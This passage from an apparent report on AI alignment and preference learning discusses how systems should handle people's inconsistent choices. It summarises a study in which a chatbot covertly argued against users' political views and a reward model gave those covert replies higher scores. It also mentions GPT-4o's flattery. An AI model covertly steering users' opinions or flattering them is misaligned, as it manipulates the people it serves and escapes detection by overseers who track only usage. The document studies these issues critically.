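*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tests how far a chatbot can change people's opinions. In the study, 3,160 American voters used a chatbot for four weeks and were then split into three groups for another eight. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the person's own view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them ended with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

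The open conversation moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, which could easily be chance. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the effect was 0.36 standard deviations for the open conversation and 0.034 for the covert argument. The covert effect was barely statistically significant in the direction the researchers had predicted.

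One reason for the gap is that 40% of the covert group never came across the argument. But even among people who did, the estimated effect was only 0.068. Timing also matters, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, while people in the covert group might have come across the argument weeks before. In an earlier part of the study, a chatbot spoke favourably about social media to people who had been paid to discuss it. This moved their views by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later.

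These results are more reassuring about chatbots that slip opinions into conversations about other things than about systems that help people work out what they want. Someone who asks an assistant which job to take, or which treatment to have, starts a long conversation about the preference the assistant will then act on, which is much more like the open conversation than the covert one. Few people have settled views on basic income, which is partly why the researchers chose it, but people also lack settled views on many of the decisions they ask for help with.

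Covert influence may also be harder to remove through training. Velez and colleagues used a reward model from Liu and colleagues' Skywork series to score both kinds of reply to the same messages, and it gave the covert replies higher scores. People in the covert group noticed something, since they rated their chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. But they used it just as much during the study, so a company that tracked only use would have missed this.

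People may learn something while talking to a system, so it need not always act on the opinion they held beforehand. A developer can at least record their preferences before and after the conversation, and check whether the system's arguments push people towards whatever is easiest or most profitable for it to provide.

### Correcting people's mistakes

One answer to all these conflicts is to give people what they would choose if they made no errors. The best argument for it is that people often want this themselves. The party guest wants the host to take the bowl away, and many participants in the revision experiments changed their choices when they saw a conflict. This approach also yields a clear rule in the two-self model, where the platform should stop making videos more tempting once p reaches 0.55.

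But someone has to decide which choice was the error, and they cannot tell from behaviour alone in the case of the coffee drinker's cycle or the two wordings of the disease problem. A company that is allowed to overrule its customers' mistakes will also be tempted to treat any choice it finds inconvenient as a mistake.

Defenders can reply that the system should correct only errors that we can identify without knowing what the person ought to want, such as misreading a price or getting a sum wrong. This is much safer, but it does not address most of the hard cases, such as the Twitter user who lingers on an angry post without having misread anything.

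### Acting only where choices agree

A more cautious standard, associated with the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, relies on people's choices only where they don't conflict. In its simplest form, x counts as better than y if the person is sometimes offered both and never chooses y on those occasions.

This rule can't produce a cycle if the person has also chosen from the full menu. Suppose it ranked x above y, y above z and z above x, and the person was offered all three. They could not choose y because x is available, z because y is available, or x because z is available. But they have to choose one, so the three rankings can't all be right.

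Suppose the coffee drinker takes x when all three cups are on the tray. The rule then ranks x above y and y above z. It doesn't rank x against z, because the drinker takes z when offered only those two but x when y is there as well. No cup ranks above x, so the machine from the start of the report can pour x without anyone deciding which of the drinker's choices was a mistake.

But the rule would have approved y or z equally if the drinker had chosen one of those. It never ranks anything on a menu above what the person chose from it, so it cannot show that the late-night viewer should have stopped. It also ranks fewer options the less consistent people's choices are. Only five of the 52 people in the second kidney study answered all six repeated cases consistently, and a single careless answer is enough to erase a preference. One can leave out plainly careless answers, but that again requires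 deciding what counts as a mistake.

A system can sometimes leave a person's preference unresolved. If their choices conflict, it can ask them again, show them both options or report that their preference is unclear. This works well for a shopping assistant, but less well when a decision can't wait, such as which patient should receive a donor kidney that day.

### Keeping options open

The economist Robert Sugden has defended a standard that protects people's opportunity to get whatever they turn out to want. It doesn't require a true ranking of the options or a judgement about what is best for people. A machine that followed it would offer the drinker all three cups, and the drinker could choose a different one tomorrow without explaining why. The standard is appealing because it treats people as responsible for their own choices, including the inconsistent ones.

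One objection to leaving the choice to people is that a system must still order the options. A feed with a million videos must put one of them first, and the order will affect what people watch. Another is that people sometimes want fewer options, like a guest who hopes the host will take away a bowl of snacks.

A defender can answer that being able to limit oneself is also an opportunity. A video app could let people set a bedtime after which it stops playing. But if viewers can remove the limit whenever they want, it is useless to those who need it, and if they can't, their earlier preference overrides their current one. People could decide in advance how hard the limit should be to remove, though this compromise still puts the earlier preference first. Controls also have to work. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which people struggled to get the recommendations they said they wanted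 even with controls.

Opportunity is also little help when one person chooses for another. For example, giving a doctor more ways to allocate a kidney doesn't benefit the patient who doesn't receive it.

### Norms for the system's role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target for most AI systems. People form preferences from their reasons and values, and those preferences change over time and across settings, so a general-purpose assistant has no fixed set of preferences to match. They propose that a system should follow norms suited to its role, as a good assistant would, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those norms.

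The GPT-4o case illustrates what this could add. We expect a good adviser to tell us when we are wrong, even if we would enjoy being told that we are right. OpenAI's document on how its models should behave already included a norm against flattery. If OpenAI had treated that norm as a condition for release, the favourable ratings would not have been enough to release the model.

However, norms leave a lot open. A good waiter brings what the customer ordered, so in matters of taste, a system that follows the norm still has to rely on the customer's preferences. Tan and colleagues accept that learning from preferences can work for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. It is also unclear who gets to write the norms when people disagree. A company that writes them alone may choose ones that suit it, and if it asks the public, it has to elicit judgements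 that may be as unstable as the ones about kidneys.

General rules might be easier to agree on than particular cases. People who disagree about which of two patients should get a kidney, or who change their own minds from day to day, might still agree that it should go to the one who has waited longer when the case is close. But some participants in the revision experiments endorsed both a rule and its opposite, so agreement with a general rule can be shallow too. Before a hospital adopts such a rule, it should ask people about it more than once and show them some of the decisions it would lead to, to see whether they still support it.
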